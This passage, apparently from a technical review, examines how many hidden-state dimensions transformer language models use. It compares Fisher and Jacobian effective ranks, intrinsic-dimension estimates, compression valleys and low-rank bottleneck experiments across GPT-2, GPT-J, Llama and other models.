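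Wang and colleagues developed this matrix for steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. They wanted to change one feature of the output, such as the tense of a verb, while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. They could compute the full matrix for GPT-2 Small because its width is only 768. The table gives the matrix's effective rank over 100 contexts per layer.

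| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Median effective rank | Middle half of contexts | Median as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 14.0 to 25.4 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 20.7 to 41.7 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 116.5 | 39.3 to 151.5 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 131.0 | 51.7 to 154.3 | 17.1% |

This is probably the cleanest measurement of local sensitivity available, because it uses single inputs, the full spectrum and the actual next-token distribution. Like the cumulative Jacobians, it shows fewer important directions at layers further from the output. The effective rank also varies widely between contexts. At layer 11, it was below 52 for a quarter of the contexts and above 154 for another quarter. One likely reason is that contexts differ in how many next tokens are plausible. When nearly all the probability lies on two tokens, only the difference between their logits matters much, so one direction can account for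 most of the sensitivity.

The medians were much lower for two models with about 8 billion parameters. They were 4.3, 5.6 and 4.5 at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3 8B, and 3.2, 4.5 and 6.1 at layers 6, 18 and 27 of Qwen3 8B. Both models have a width of 4,096, but for these models Wang and colleagues used an approximation that restricts the Fisher matrix to about a thousand tokens that hold most of the probability, and finds only 50 directions. It therefore could not have produced an effective rank as high as the 131 for GPT-2 Small.

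Wang and colleagues take the concentration within the 50 directions as a sign that these capture essentially all of the sensitivity. The eigenvalues they report allow a rough check. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the largest computed eigenvalue was typically about 4,000 times the smallest. If the 50 directions are the leading ones, each of the 4,046 missing eigenvalues could be nearly as large as the smallest computed one, and their sum could equal the largest. That could raise the effective rank from 5.6 to several dozen. At layer 6 of Qwen3 8B, the ratio was about 120,000, and the same calculation keeps the effective rank in single digits. So the very low figures are well supported at some layers and less so at others.

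*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* reports a similar pattern across several models, with the participation ratio of the pullback Fisher matrix growing gradually with depth but staying far below the width. The study also tested the matrix by running the model on altered hidden states. At almost every layer, random pushes along the leading eigenvectors changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than equally large pushes orthogonal to them. Half the quadratic form predicted the KL divergence well for moderately small pushes, so the matrix captures how a real model responds to small changes.

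That study's matrix covers the hidden states of all positions at once, because earlier positions also influence the prediction through attention. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that a message of n tokens enters the model as n·d numbers but affects the next token only through one final vector of width d. At least (n − 1)·d directions therefore have no first-order effect on that token. For a ten-token message, this is at least 90 percent of the directions, regardless of what the model has learned. Many of these directions may still affect later tokens.

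### What the detached Jacobian measures

The most striking claims of low dimensionality come from a different matrix. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that one can write a transformer's computation for a given input as a sum of matrix products, with one matrix for each input token:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₙxₙ.

The x's are the token embeddings, and y is the vector that enters the unembedding. To obtain the matrices, Golden runs the model on the input, then takes derivatives while holding the model's nonlinear parts at the values they had in that run. These fixed values are the number by which each normalisation layer divides the state, the attention weights, and the feed-forward network's gate, which scales each entry. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian.

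The activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), which several of these models use, shows how this differs from an ordinary derivative. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and Swish is 1.762. Holding the sigmoid constant gives a detached derivative of 0.881, and multiplying this by x gives exactly 1.762. The ordinary derivative also includes the change in the sigmoid, so it is 1.091, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18 instead. But when x rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109. The ordinary derivative gives this change correctly, while the detached one gives 0.088.

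The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one input, but it does not measure how the output responds when the input changes. Golden's later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports reconstructing the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden also says that the matrix is extremely different at inputs a short distance away.

The low-dimensional finding rests mainly on the stable rank of these matrices for 100 short phrases, such as "Should have known". The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For the first token of each phrase, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The stable rank can never exceed the participation ratio, and it is even more sensitive to a single large value. For the made-up spectrum of one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the stable rank is 1.99, while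 the effective rank from squared values is about 20. A stable rank near one shows that a single direction dominates, but the model may still need the other directions.

The exact reconstruction adds little support here, because a rank-one matrix can always map one known vector x to one known vector y. One such matrix is yxᵀ divided by the squared length of x. Finding a few directions that work for many inputs is harder, and each new input needs new detached matrices.

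Golden's matrices also start from the token embeddings. For Llama 3.2 3B, Golden measures the map from the embeddings to each successive layer and finds that its stable rank falls with depth. A bottleneck at a middle layer depends instead on the map from that layer to the output. Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden's numbers as independent evidence for the narrowing they found. A few directions dominate in both results, but the matrices are different, and stable rank would be lower than effective rank even for the same matrix.

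### Pooling the directions over many inputs

A fixed bottleneck has to serve every input, so the pooled rank may be more relevant than the local rank. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, set out to estimate a pooled rank. They define the causal dimensionality of a layer as the effective rank of

Σ = average over inputs of J(x)ᵀJ(x),

where J(x) is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits on input x. None of the matrices J(x)ᵀJ(x) has a negative eigenvalue, so effects on different inputs add up and cannot cancel, as they can when one averages the Jacobians themselves. A direction that matters for one input in a hundred still appears in Σ, with a hundredth of the weight. This makes Σ a sensible basis for a soft pooled rank, although it does not weight the logits by probability as the Fisher matrix does.

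Sarkar and Deka did not compute Σ. By their count it would take some 2,300 backward passes per input for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model of width 2,304. They estimated its effective rank indirectly, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the autoencoder chooses from a dictionary of many thousands. The estimate for layer 12 took four steps:

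1. Over 200 texts, multiply each feature's activation by the derivative of a measure of output change with respect to that activation, and average the absolute values. This is a form of attribution patching, a cheap estimate of how much each feature affects the output.
2. In the smallest dictionary, which has 16,384 features, set a threshold that the top 2 percent of features pass.
3. Keep that threshold fixed and count the features above it in six larger dictionaries, the largest with 1,048,576 features.
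4. Fit a curve that levels off as the dictionary grows, and take its ceiling as the causal dimensionality.

The seven counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. Sarkar and Deka attribute the initial dip to features that split in two, with each half falling below the threshold. They fitted the curve to only the last four counts. The curve's ceiling was about 1,990, or 86 percent of the width. Repeated fits on resampled data gave a 95 percent interval from 545 to 5,130. The upper end is impossible because the layer has only 2,304 dimensions. A more conventional interval ran from 0 to 4,225.

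The count had not levelled off at the largest dictionary. The last doubling of the dictionary nearly doubled it, from 763 to 1,427, so the ceiling of 1,990 is an extrapolation. It comes from a curve with two free parameters fitted to four data points, and the fit is poor at one of them, where the curve gives about 275 features and Sarkar and Deka counted 532. They regard the ratio of the ceiling to the width as more robust, because a second type of curve gave 77 percent instead of 86. But both curves use the same counts and the same threshold, and a stricter threshold would have lowered the counts and probably the ceiling.

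A more basic problem with treating features as dimensions is that several features can point in nearly the same direction, and the count depends on the autoencoder as well as on the language model. With a different family of autoencoders, which let more features fire at once in the larger dictionaries, the count reached 28,801, more than twelve times the width of the layer. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the count in the smallest dictionary from 328 to 3,040. Sarkar and Deka also built a toy model with 50 known causal directions, and the autoencoders they trained on it recovered none of them in 24 runs. They conclude that their count reflects which activation patterns have consequences and does not recover a set of causal directions.

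Their second figure, a participation ratio of about 280, does not need a threshold. Like the first, it comes from the features' attribution scores, not the eigenvalues of Σ. The abstract calls it a lower bound on the causal dimensionality, but the main text describes it as a heuristic and says the bound is not a theorem. Taken at face value, 280 dimensions would be 12 percent of the width.

Sarkar and Deka also report that causal dimensionality does not grow with model size, because Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B both had exactly 328 causal features. They set each model's threshold to select its top 2 percent of 16,384 features, so both counts had to be 328. The count was also 328 at each of eight depths in Gemma-2-2B for the same reason. They acknowledge that the match is automatic and rely instead on the similar shape of the two models' score distributions. For example, 336 of the smaller model's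 features passed the larger model's threshold. But similar scores at one dictionary size do not show that the two layers have the same number of important dimensions, especially since Gemma-2-9B has a width of 3,584.

| Source | Model and starting point | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | one at a time | effective rank 29 of 768 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | one at a time | effective rank 5.6, from 50 of 4,096 directions |
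| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | averages over 1,000 samples | effective rank 6.7 of 4,096 |
| Golden | Qwen 3 4B, first token's embedding | one at a time | stable rank 1.01 |
| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 200 texts together | about 1,990 of 2,304, interval 545 to 5,130 |
| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 200 texts together | participation ratio about 280 |

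The pooled figures are far higher than the local ones, as expected if the directions that matter change from input to input. The size of the gap is much less certain, because none of these studies measured both counts at the same layer of the same model, and the pooled estimate could be several times too high. Even so, 280 or 545 directions would be far more than the figure for any single state of the 8-billion-parameter models. Calculating Σ directly for GPT-2 Small would resolve much of this uncertainty, and it should be feasible because Wang and colleagues have already computed full Jacobians for that model.

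### Small changes and removals

Derivatives describe how the output responds to small changes around the current hidden state, which can be very different from how it responds when a component is removed. For example, the function tanh(x) flattens out near 1 for large x. At x = 5 its derivative is 0.0002, so x appears almost irrelevant, but setting x to zero moves the output from 0.9999 to 0. At x = 0 the derivative is 1, its maximum, but setting x to zero changes nothing. Language models contain many functions that flatten out, including the softmax, so small changes along the direction that makes a prediction confident may barely affect that prediction.

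On 1,000 features, Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of exact activation patching, which substitutes a different activation and reruns the model. Among the highest-scoring 5 percent, the correlation exceeded 0.95. But it was only 0.19 with the effects of setting a feature to its average, which was not clearly different from no correlation, and 0.36 with the effects of setting it to zero. The correlation with zeroing was low even though the score, an activation times a derivative, is the first-order estimate of what zeroing would do.

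Derivatives taken at several points can predict the effect of a change better than derivatives taken at one. Cavanagh and colleagues took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 single-token changes to each. For each change, they added up the Fisher length along the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, recomputing the derivatives at points along the line. For Qwen3-0.6B, this length had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual change in the next-token distribution, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary distance between the embeddings. They note that a direction with no effect at the start of the line may have one further along. They tested changes to the input, not to a middle layer, and a high rank correlation doesn't show that the lengths give the right KL divergence.

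A bottleneck also makes large changes to each state, because it removes the state's entire component along the discarded directions. The derivatives can suggest which directions to keep, but finding out how many are enough requires running the model with the others removed.

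## How many dimensions the hidden states occupy

The obvious choice is for a bottleneck to keep the directions along which hidden states vary most. If the states of a middle layer lay close to a flat, low-dimensional region, projecting them onto it would barely change them. Estimates of that region's dimension range from about one to more than 3,600 for Llama models of width 4,096. Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the states, prepare them and count the dimensions.

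### The same formula, very different results

Thomas computed the effective rank of hidden states from sequences of 512 tokens, using unsquared singular values.

| Depth | GPT-2 (width 768) | GPT-J (width 4,096) | OPT 6.7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 18.4 | 21.0 | 350.1 |
| Layer 3 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 25.5 |
| Layer 6 | 25.1 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Layer 12 | 53.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| Layer 20 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 119.1 |
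| Last layer | 83.0 | 83.0 | 122.3 |

At least one of the depth labels for GPT-2 must be wrong, since this version has only 12 layers. Thomas attributes the low values at the embedding to the small number of distinct tokens in a sequence, and OPT's value of 350 to its learned position vectors, which give each position its own direction. But 512 tokens of ordinary English include well over a hundred distinct tokens, so a value near 20 suggests either that the text is repetitive or that the embeddings lie mostly along a few directions.

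*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* uses the same formula and reports that the residual stream fills about 90 percent of its dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was 3,664 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23. The outputs that attention adds to the stream had effective ranks of 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654 at the same layers, or roughly 60 percent of the width. The paper attributes the lower ranks mainly to the last matrix in the attention block, which shrinks some directions much more than others.

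The 90 percent figure has exceptions. The middle layer of Qwen3 4B had an effective rank of 990 out of 2,560, lower than the 1,122 of its attention outputs. Qwen3 8B had an effective rank of 3,140 out of 4,096 on Chinese text but 2,000 on code from GitHub.

Thomas's table lists an effective rank between 14 and 83 for GPT-2, while *Dimensional Collapse* reports 656 out of 768 in the model's middle layer.

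A third result seems to support the low figures. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, found that 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variance in six models, including GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Sample, centring and measure

Thomas used 512 states at a time and *Dimensional Collapse* used 10 million. A matrix with 512 rows cannot have a rank above 512, and small samples also lower the softer counts. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

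1/measured ≈ 1/inputs + 1/neurons + 1/true value.

The middle term accounts for brain recordings capturing only some of the neurons. In a language model we can record every entry of the hidden state, so the main concern is the number of inputs. If the true participation ratio is 1,000, the estimate is about 340 with 512 independent inputs and about 46 with 48 inputs. Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, but its curve across layers kept roughly the right shape. It is therefore safer to compare layers on one sample than to rely on the absolute numbers.

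Thomas's figures are probably far below the limit of 512 because the 512 states come from the same short text, whose tokens share a topic, repeat words and attend to the same context. If the states were independent draws from a distribution as spread out as the one in *Dimensional Collapse*, their effective rank would be several hundred. Other passages probably occupy other directions, so pooling more text raises the count.

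Lee and Vijayan's inputs were even more alike. For each of six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, they used 200 prompts, each with five solved examples and one question, all in the same format. Many of the tokens were the markers before each question and answer.

Centring, which means subtracting the average state, also affects the result. Thomas did not do this, while the other two studies did. Suppose the states vary equally along 400 directions, and the average state is perpendicular to all of them and accounts for 90 percent of the states' total squared length. With centring, the effective rank is 400 by either formula. Without it, the effective rank is about 270 from unsquared singular values and 2.5 from squared ones. Since Thomas used unsquared values, the missing centring probably explains only part of the gap.

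Compatible results can look contradictory when they use different measures. Suppose 30 directions of a 4,096-dimensional state share 60 percent of the variance equally, and the other 4,066 equally share the remaining 40 percent. The participation ratio is then 83. The effective rank is about 420 if computed from squared singular values and about 3,490, or 85 percent of the width, if computed from unsquared ones. The same states could therefore fit both Lee and Vijayan's result and the high figures in *Dimensional Collapse*. As further evidence that the residual stream is nearly full-dimensional, *Dimensional Collapse* notes that every singular value exceeds 1 percent of the largest. But a direction at that threshold has only one ten-thousandth of the leading direction's variance.

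All three studies also limited the influence of unusually large states, which can otherwise change the results greatly. Lee and Vijayan scaled every state to the same length. Thomas measured states after layer normalisation, which has a similar effect. *Dimensional Collapse* excluded states whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean.

### Outlier dimensions and compressed middle layers

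Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal components needed to explain between 50 and 95 percent of the variance in each layer's hidden states. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count fell sharply to very few in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, it declined gradually. The sharp drop coincided with very large values in a few entries of the hidden state, called outlier dimensions. The largest absolute value in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

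Variance depends on squared values, so even a rare outlier can dominate it. Suppose one of the 1,536 entries in Qwen's hidden state is 8,000 in one state out of a hundred and zero in the rest, while each of the other entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. The outlier entry then accounts for 94 percent of the variance. Under the 90 percent rule, these states are one-dimensional, even though 99 out of 100 of them have the same value in that entry.

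The same effect seems to explain most of what Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) named the compression valley in *Layer by Layer*. They measured the entropy of the squared singular values for all the tokens in a single prompt. In Pythia 410M, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The valley deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a valley, while four other image models showed no sign of one. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the earlier ones, leads the middle layers to filter out detail.

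Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a more specific cause. In the middle layers of many models, the hidden state of the first token becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. They prove that the largest singular value satisfies

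σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the states have along any single direction. Along the first token's direction, that token contributes M and the others contribute αR.

For example, if the first state in a 512-token prompt has length 100 and all the others have length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 511, so one direction holds at least 95 percent of the total. Even if the other 511 states are all at right angles to each other, the effective rank from squared singular values is only 1.6, compared with 511 without the first token. Centring barely helps, because the average of the 512 states is short compared with the first one.

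Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's hidden state then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the paper's entropy score remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In models where the outlier builds up in several stages, they had to remove every stage to eliminate the compression.

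They still describe the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses information, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that one token causes most of the drop in entropy. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after the first token's state jumps in length, it points in nearly the same direction for every input. That state can therefore carry little information about the text, and the valley is weak evidence of how many dimensions the other tokens occupy. The nearly constant effective ranks that *Dimensional Collapse* reports for Llama 3.1 8B, with oversized states left out, also support this conclusion.

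This may also explain why Li and Subramani found no collapse in Llama or Gemma, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did. Li and Subramani recorded only the states of words. Llama and Gemma normally place a special start token before the text, and the outlier appears on that token. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally have no start token, so the outlier appears on the first word. The gradual decline in OLMo-2 is harder to explain.

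Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a similar fall and rise of effective rank within multiple-choice prompts in 14 models. The pattern was absent at the start of training. Eliasof interprets it as the middle layers compressing the prompt and the late layers comparing the answers, because a model's preference among the answers becomes strongest only after effective rank reaches its minimum. Eliasof centred the states across token positions, but this does not remove the effect of one enormous state, so the first token could account for much of this minimum too.

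### Intrinsic dimension across depth

Because principal components are straight, a curved surface can need many more of them than its intrinsic dimension, the dimension of the surface itself. Researchers usually estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring states. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so in high dimensions a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. A common estimator, TwoNN, takes the ratio μ of the second distance to the first for each of N points and computes

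d ≈ N / Σ ln μ.

The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. A later method, GRIDE, uses the ratio of distances to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied GRIDE to five models of width 4,096, using the last token of 20-token sequences. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most. It rose to a peak in the intermediate layers and then fell, as earlier work had found in a single language model. In most of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20 of 32. The peak was much lower on shuffled text, and it grew during Pythia's training. Cheng and colleagues take the peak as a sign that these layers are where the model first represents the meaning and grammar of the whole input.

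The middle layers have a high intrinsic dimension, even though the entropy within a prompt is lowest there. The choice of which hidden states to compare probably explains this better than the difference between curved and straight dimensions. Cheng and colleagues compared the states of the last tokens of many sequences, which leaves out the first token's huge state. When Chun and colleagues did the same with Llama 3, the participation ratio, which counts straight dimensions, also rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

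Later studies have extended the finding to more models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and the peak did not grow with width. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) shows a similar peak in many open-weight models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the peak in the middle layers and finds another near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

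Other recent work makes it less clear what the estimates measure. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in Qwen3 8B. But their noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and their preposition sample contained about 43. When they used 25 words of each class, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

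The estimated dimension depends on the number of different words because states of the same word cluster together. With N states and n different words, each word has N/n states on average. If the estimator uses fewer neighbours than that, it measures how one word varies with context, and if it uses many more, it measures how the words differ from each other. For 10,000 states and 128 neighbours, the change begins at about 78 different words. Osman and colleagues found the change at the predicted point in models from several families.

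Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, go further and argue that the estimates do not track the true dimension at all. The usual estimators underestimate the true dimension, and by more as it increases. A layer can stretch distances by at most some constant factor, so it cannot raise the dimension, for example by spreading a curve over a surface. On this argument, the rise in estimated dimension in the early layers must come from the estimators.

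The theorem constrains last-token states less, because it applies to a layer's entire input, including the states of earlier tokens. Two prompts that end in the same word can start with the same last-token state, which then separates as attention brings in the earlier words. The dimension of these states can therefore rise without violating the theorem. Strictly, a finite set of prompts gives only isolated points, whose dimension is zero. An estimate of 20 describes how the states spread out at the distances between the sampled texts, and depends on which texts were sampled. A linear bottleneck of width 20 might still be too narrow, because a curved 20-dimensional surface can extend in thousands of directions.

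### Effective rank during pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank during the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They computed it from the squared singular values of the last token's final-layer states across 15,000 web texts. While the training loss fell fairly steadily, the effective rank fell sharply during learning-rate warmup, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further swings late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens. Intermediate layers went through the same phases.

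During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched how often short word sequences occurred in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions, improved mostly during the later contraction. A higher effective rank therefore does not always indicate a better model.

Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model, but only when some classes were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, since token frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state's width. After pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences raised the rank, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it.

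### Variance and use

A direction with high variance need not affect the model's output. Lee and Vijayan tested this on their word-pair tasks. From the 30 components with the most variance, they picked the three along which a linear formula best predicted the answer token from the question and the marker, and the three along which it did worst. They then pushed the last token's state along each set, by the same amount, in five intermediate layers. On the country-capital task, GPT-J changed its answer in 99 percent of trials for the first set and 1 percent for the second. The difference was much smaller for Gemma 3 27B on the product-company task, where the model changed its answer in 9 percent of trials for the first set and 6 percent for the second.

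Information can survive a collapse in variance. In the compressed middle layers that Li and Subramani identified, a few outlier dimensions held nearly all the variance, but simple classifiers could still identify a word's grammatical form, such as its tense or number, with high accuracy. The smaller differences between states remained, and later layers could still use them. A bottleneck that kept only the highest-variance directions might remove those differences.

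## What happens when hidden states are forced through a narrow bottleneck

A bottleneck experiment directly tests how many dimensions a trained model needs. One found that 256 directions were enough for GPT-J, and another found that Llama 3 8B needed 1,886, although both models' hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Much of the difference probably comes from the experimental setups.

### How the experiment works

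The linear version has five steps:

1. Run the model on sample texts and record every token's hidden state at the chosen layer.
2. Compute the average state μ and k directions, usually the leading principal components, and make these directions the columns of a matrix V.
3. On a test text, replace each hidden state h at that layer with μ + VVᵀ(h − μ).
4. Run the remaining layers as usual.
5. Compare the predictions with the original model's, using next-token agreement, KL divergence or perplexity, and repeat for other values of k.

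The new state still has d entries, so it fits the next layer, but k numbers determine all of them. A nonlinear version replaces V with an autoencoder, which is a pair of small networks. One turns the state into k numbers, and the other rebuilds the state from them. An autoencoder can also represent states that lie on a curved surface.

Finding the directions from the same hidden states used for testing overstates how well a bottleneck preserves hidden states in general. With 512 tokens, for example, 512 directions reproduce every state perfectly, even if the states are random vectors. Directions from one text may fit another text much less well.

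Narrowing many layers does more damage than narrowing one, because each layer works from states that earlier bottlenecks have already distorted. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, saw errors build up this way when replacing whole blocks of Mistral 7B with low-rank linear maps. Replacing only the last block with a map of rank 773 raised perplexity by 1.71, from about 11.3. Replacing five blocks raised it by 151.

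The effect also depends on which positions pass through the bottleneck. If only the last position does, later layers can still attend to the intact states of all earlier tokens. If every position does, later layers get only the information about the text that the bottleneck lets through.

Experimenters also differ in what they project. With P = VVᵀ, and f for what a layer computes from the state, there are three common versions (leaving out μ):

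- projecting the state itself, so that h becomes Ph
- projecting a layer's input, which gives h + f(Ph)
- projecting a layer's output, which gives h + Pf(h)

Projecting the hidden state itself is the only strict bottleneck. If only a layer's input is projected, the full state still reaches the next layer, which may use information that the projection removed. Projecting every layer's output confines the layers' additions to k dimensions but leaves the token's embedding intact. The GPT-J experiment projected inputs and the Llama experiment projected outputs, so both were less restrictive in this respect than a true bottleneck of the same width.

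### When an error changes the top token

Whether a reconstruction error changes the top token depends on the gap between the two leading logits. Let A be the original model's top token and B the runner-up, and let w(A) and w(B) be their rows in the unembedding matrix. If x is the vector that enters the unembedding, the gap is

g = (w(A) − w(B)) · x.

If the bottleneck changes the hidden state x by e, the logit gap g between tokens A and B becomes g + (w(A) − w(B)) · e, where w(A) and w(B) are the tokens' unembedding vectors. B overtakes A if the new gap is negative. Only the component of e along w(A) − w(B) affects the gap. If w(A) − w(B) has length 2, e has length 5, and the cosine between them is −0.1, the gap shrinks by 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.

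The table shows what this does to two predictions in which A and B have practically all the probability.

| Prediction | Gap before | Probability of A before | Gap after | Probability of A after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 nats |
| Confident | 5 | 0.993 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.005 nats |

The same error changes the top token of the undecided prediction but hardly affects the confident one. It also produces about 25 times as much KL divergence in the undecided case as in the confident case.

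Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bottleneck's error shrinks the gap by 4 at k = 64, 2 at k = 128, 1 at k = 256 and 0.5 at k = 512. The confident prediction keeps its top token at all four widths, while the undecided one keeps its top token only at k = 512. The practical rank on a given text therefore depends on how many of its predictions have small gaps. An error can also widen the gap, so not all of these predictions change.

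The overall size of a change in the logits is a poor guide to whether the top token will flip. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged, but lowering the top logit by 0.4 and raising the runner-up by 0.4 flips it if the two were less than 0.8 apart. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that the unembedding directions that move the logits least overall can still matter a great deal for the prediction.

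### Projecting the inputs of GPT-J's layers

Thomas speeds up GPT-J by projecting the inputs of the linear maps in every layer onto their k leading directions. This saves time because a model generating text one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A projected input needs only a precomputed matrix with k columns instead of the full matrix's 4,096.

The method also has a gate, which checks each token at each layer. The gate divides the length of the part that the projection would discard by the length of the whole input. If this ratio is below a threshold ε, the model uses the projected input; otherwise it does the full computation. Thomas ran the model without the gate as a control.

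| Directions kept | Gate threshold ε | Share of computations projected | Perplexity ratio | Next-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.15 | 20.1% | 1.006 | 99% |
| 64 | no gate | 100% | 564 | 6.7% |
| 128 | 0.15 | 81.9% | 1.005 | 96.5% |
| 128 | no gate | 100% | 1.52 | 71.3% |
| 256 | 0.05 | 77.2% | 0.997 | 99.2% |
| 256 | no gate | 100% | 0.992 | 98.6% |

The gate sends tokens that fit badly through the full computation, so the gated results do not show that k directions are enough. With 64 directions and a threshold of 0.15, about four-fifths of the computations used all 4,096 dimensions. The runs without a gate test width directly. In those runs, 32 directions gave a perplexity ratio of 5,597, and the model became usable somewhere between 128 and 256 directions.

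This transition may look sharper than it is. Dividing each run's perplexity by its ratio gives the original model's perplexity, which should be the same in every run on the same text. It comes to about 9.3 for the runs with 32, 64 and 128 directions, but 1.7 for the run with 256. The runs therefore seem to have used different texts, even though Thomas describes only one 512-token text for all the experiments.

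A perplexity of 1.7 is also very low. It means that GPT-J gave the actual next token a probability of 58 percent on average (the geometric mean), compared with 11 percent at a perplexity of 9.3. GPT-2, which is about fifty times smaller, had the same perplexity of 1.73 in the gated experiments, but Salfati measured 47 for it on Wikipedia text. The most likely explanation is that Thomas's text repeats itself, so both models could copy from earlier passages. The logit gaps would then be unusually large and the states would occupy unusually few directions, both of which would help a narrow projection succeed.

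The directions also seem to come from the same 512 tokens used in the test. If so, 256 directions are half of the most these states could span. For these reasons, 256 is probably too few for ordinary text the projection was not fitted to.

Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. With 256 directions and a threshold of 0.10, the gate reportedly projected 99.8 percent of computations across the model. But the breakdown by layer gives 53 percent for layer 15, which would pull the average over 28 layers below 99 percent even if every other layer were at 100 percent. In free generation over 50 tokens, the ungated run with 256 directions matched the original completely. A gated run that projected every computation should have given the same result, but it matched 80 percent.

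Projection harmed OPT 6.7B's predictions much more. With 64 directions and a threshold of 0.05, the gate projected only a quarter of the computations, and each projection discarded less than 5 percent of the input's length, or 0.25 percent of its squared length. Perplexity still rose 3.8-fold, and next-token agreement fell to 63 percent. At a threshold of 0.15, perplexity rose 84-fold. Thomas attributes this to OPT's learned position vectors, but GPT-2 also has them and was almost unaffected in the same test.

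Thomas also argues that errors do not compound, because a token that takes the short route in one layer may get the full computation in the next, which corrects the drift. But a full computation on a distorted state gives a distorted result, and OPT's failure suggests that tiny errors in a minority of computations can accumulate.

### GPT-2 on text it was not fitted to

Salfati computed the principal components from 8,192 tokens of WikiText-2 and ran the test on 16 other samples from the same collection. For the test, Salfati projected the hidden states at blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2, which has 12 blocks and a width of 768.

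| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 73 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 11 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 3.1 |
| 768 (no projection) | 100% | 47 | 1 |

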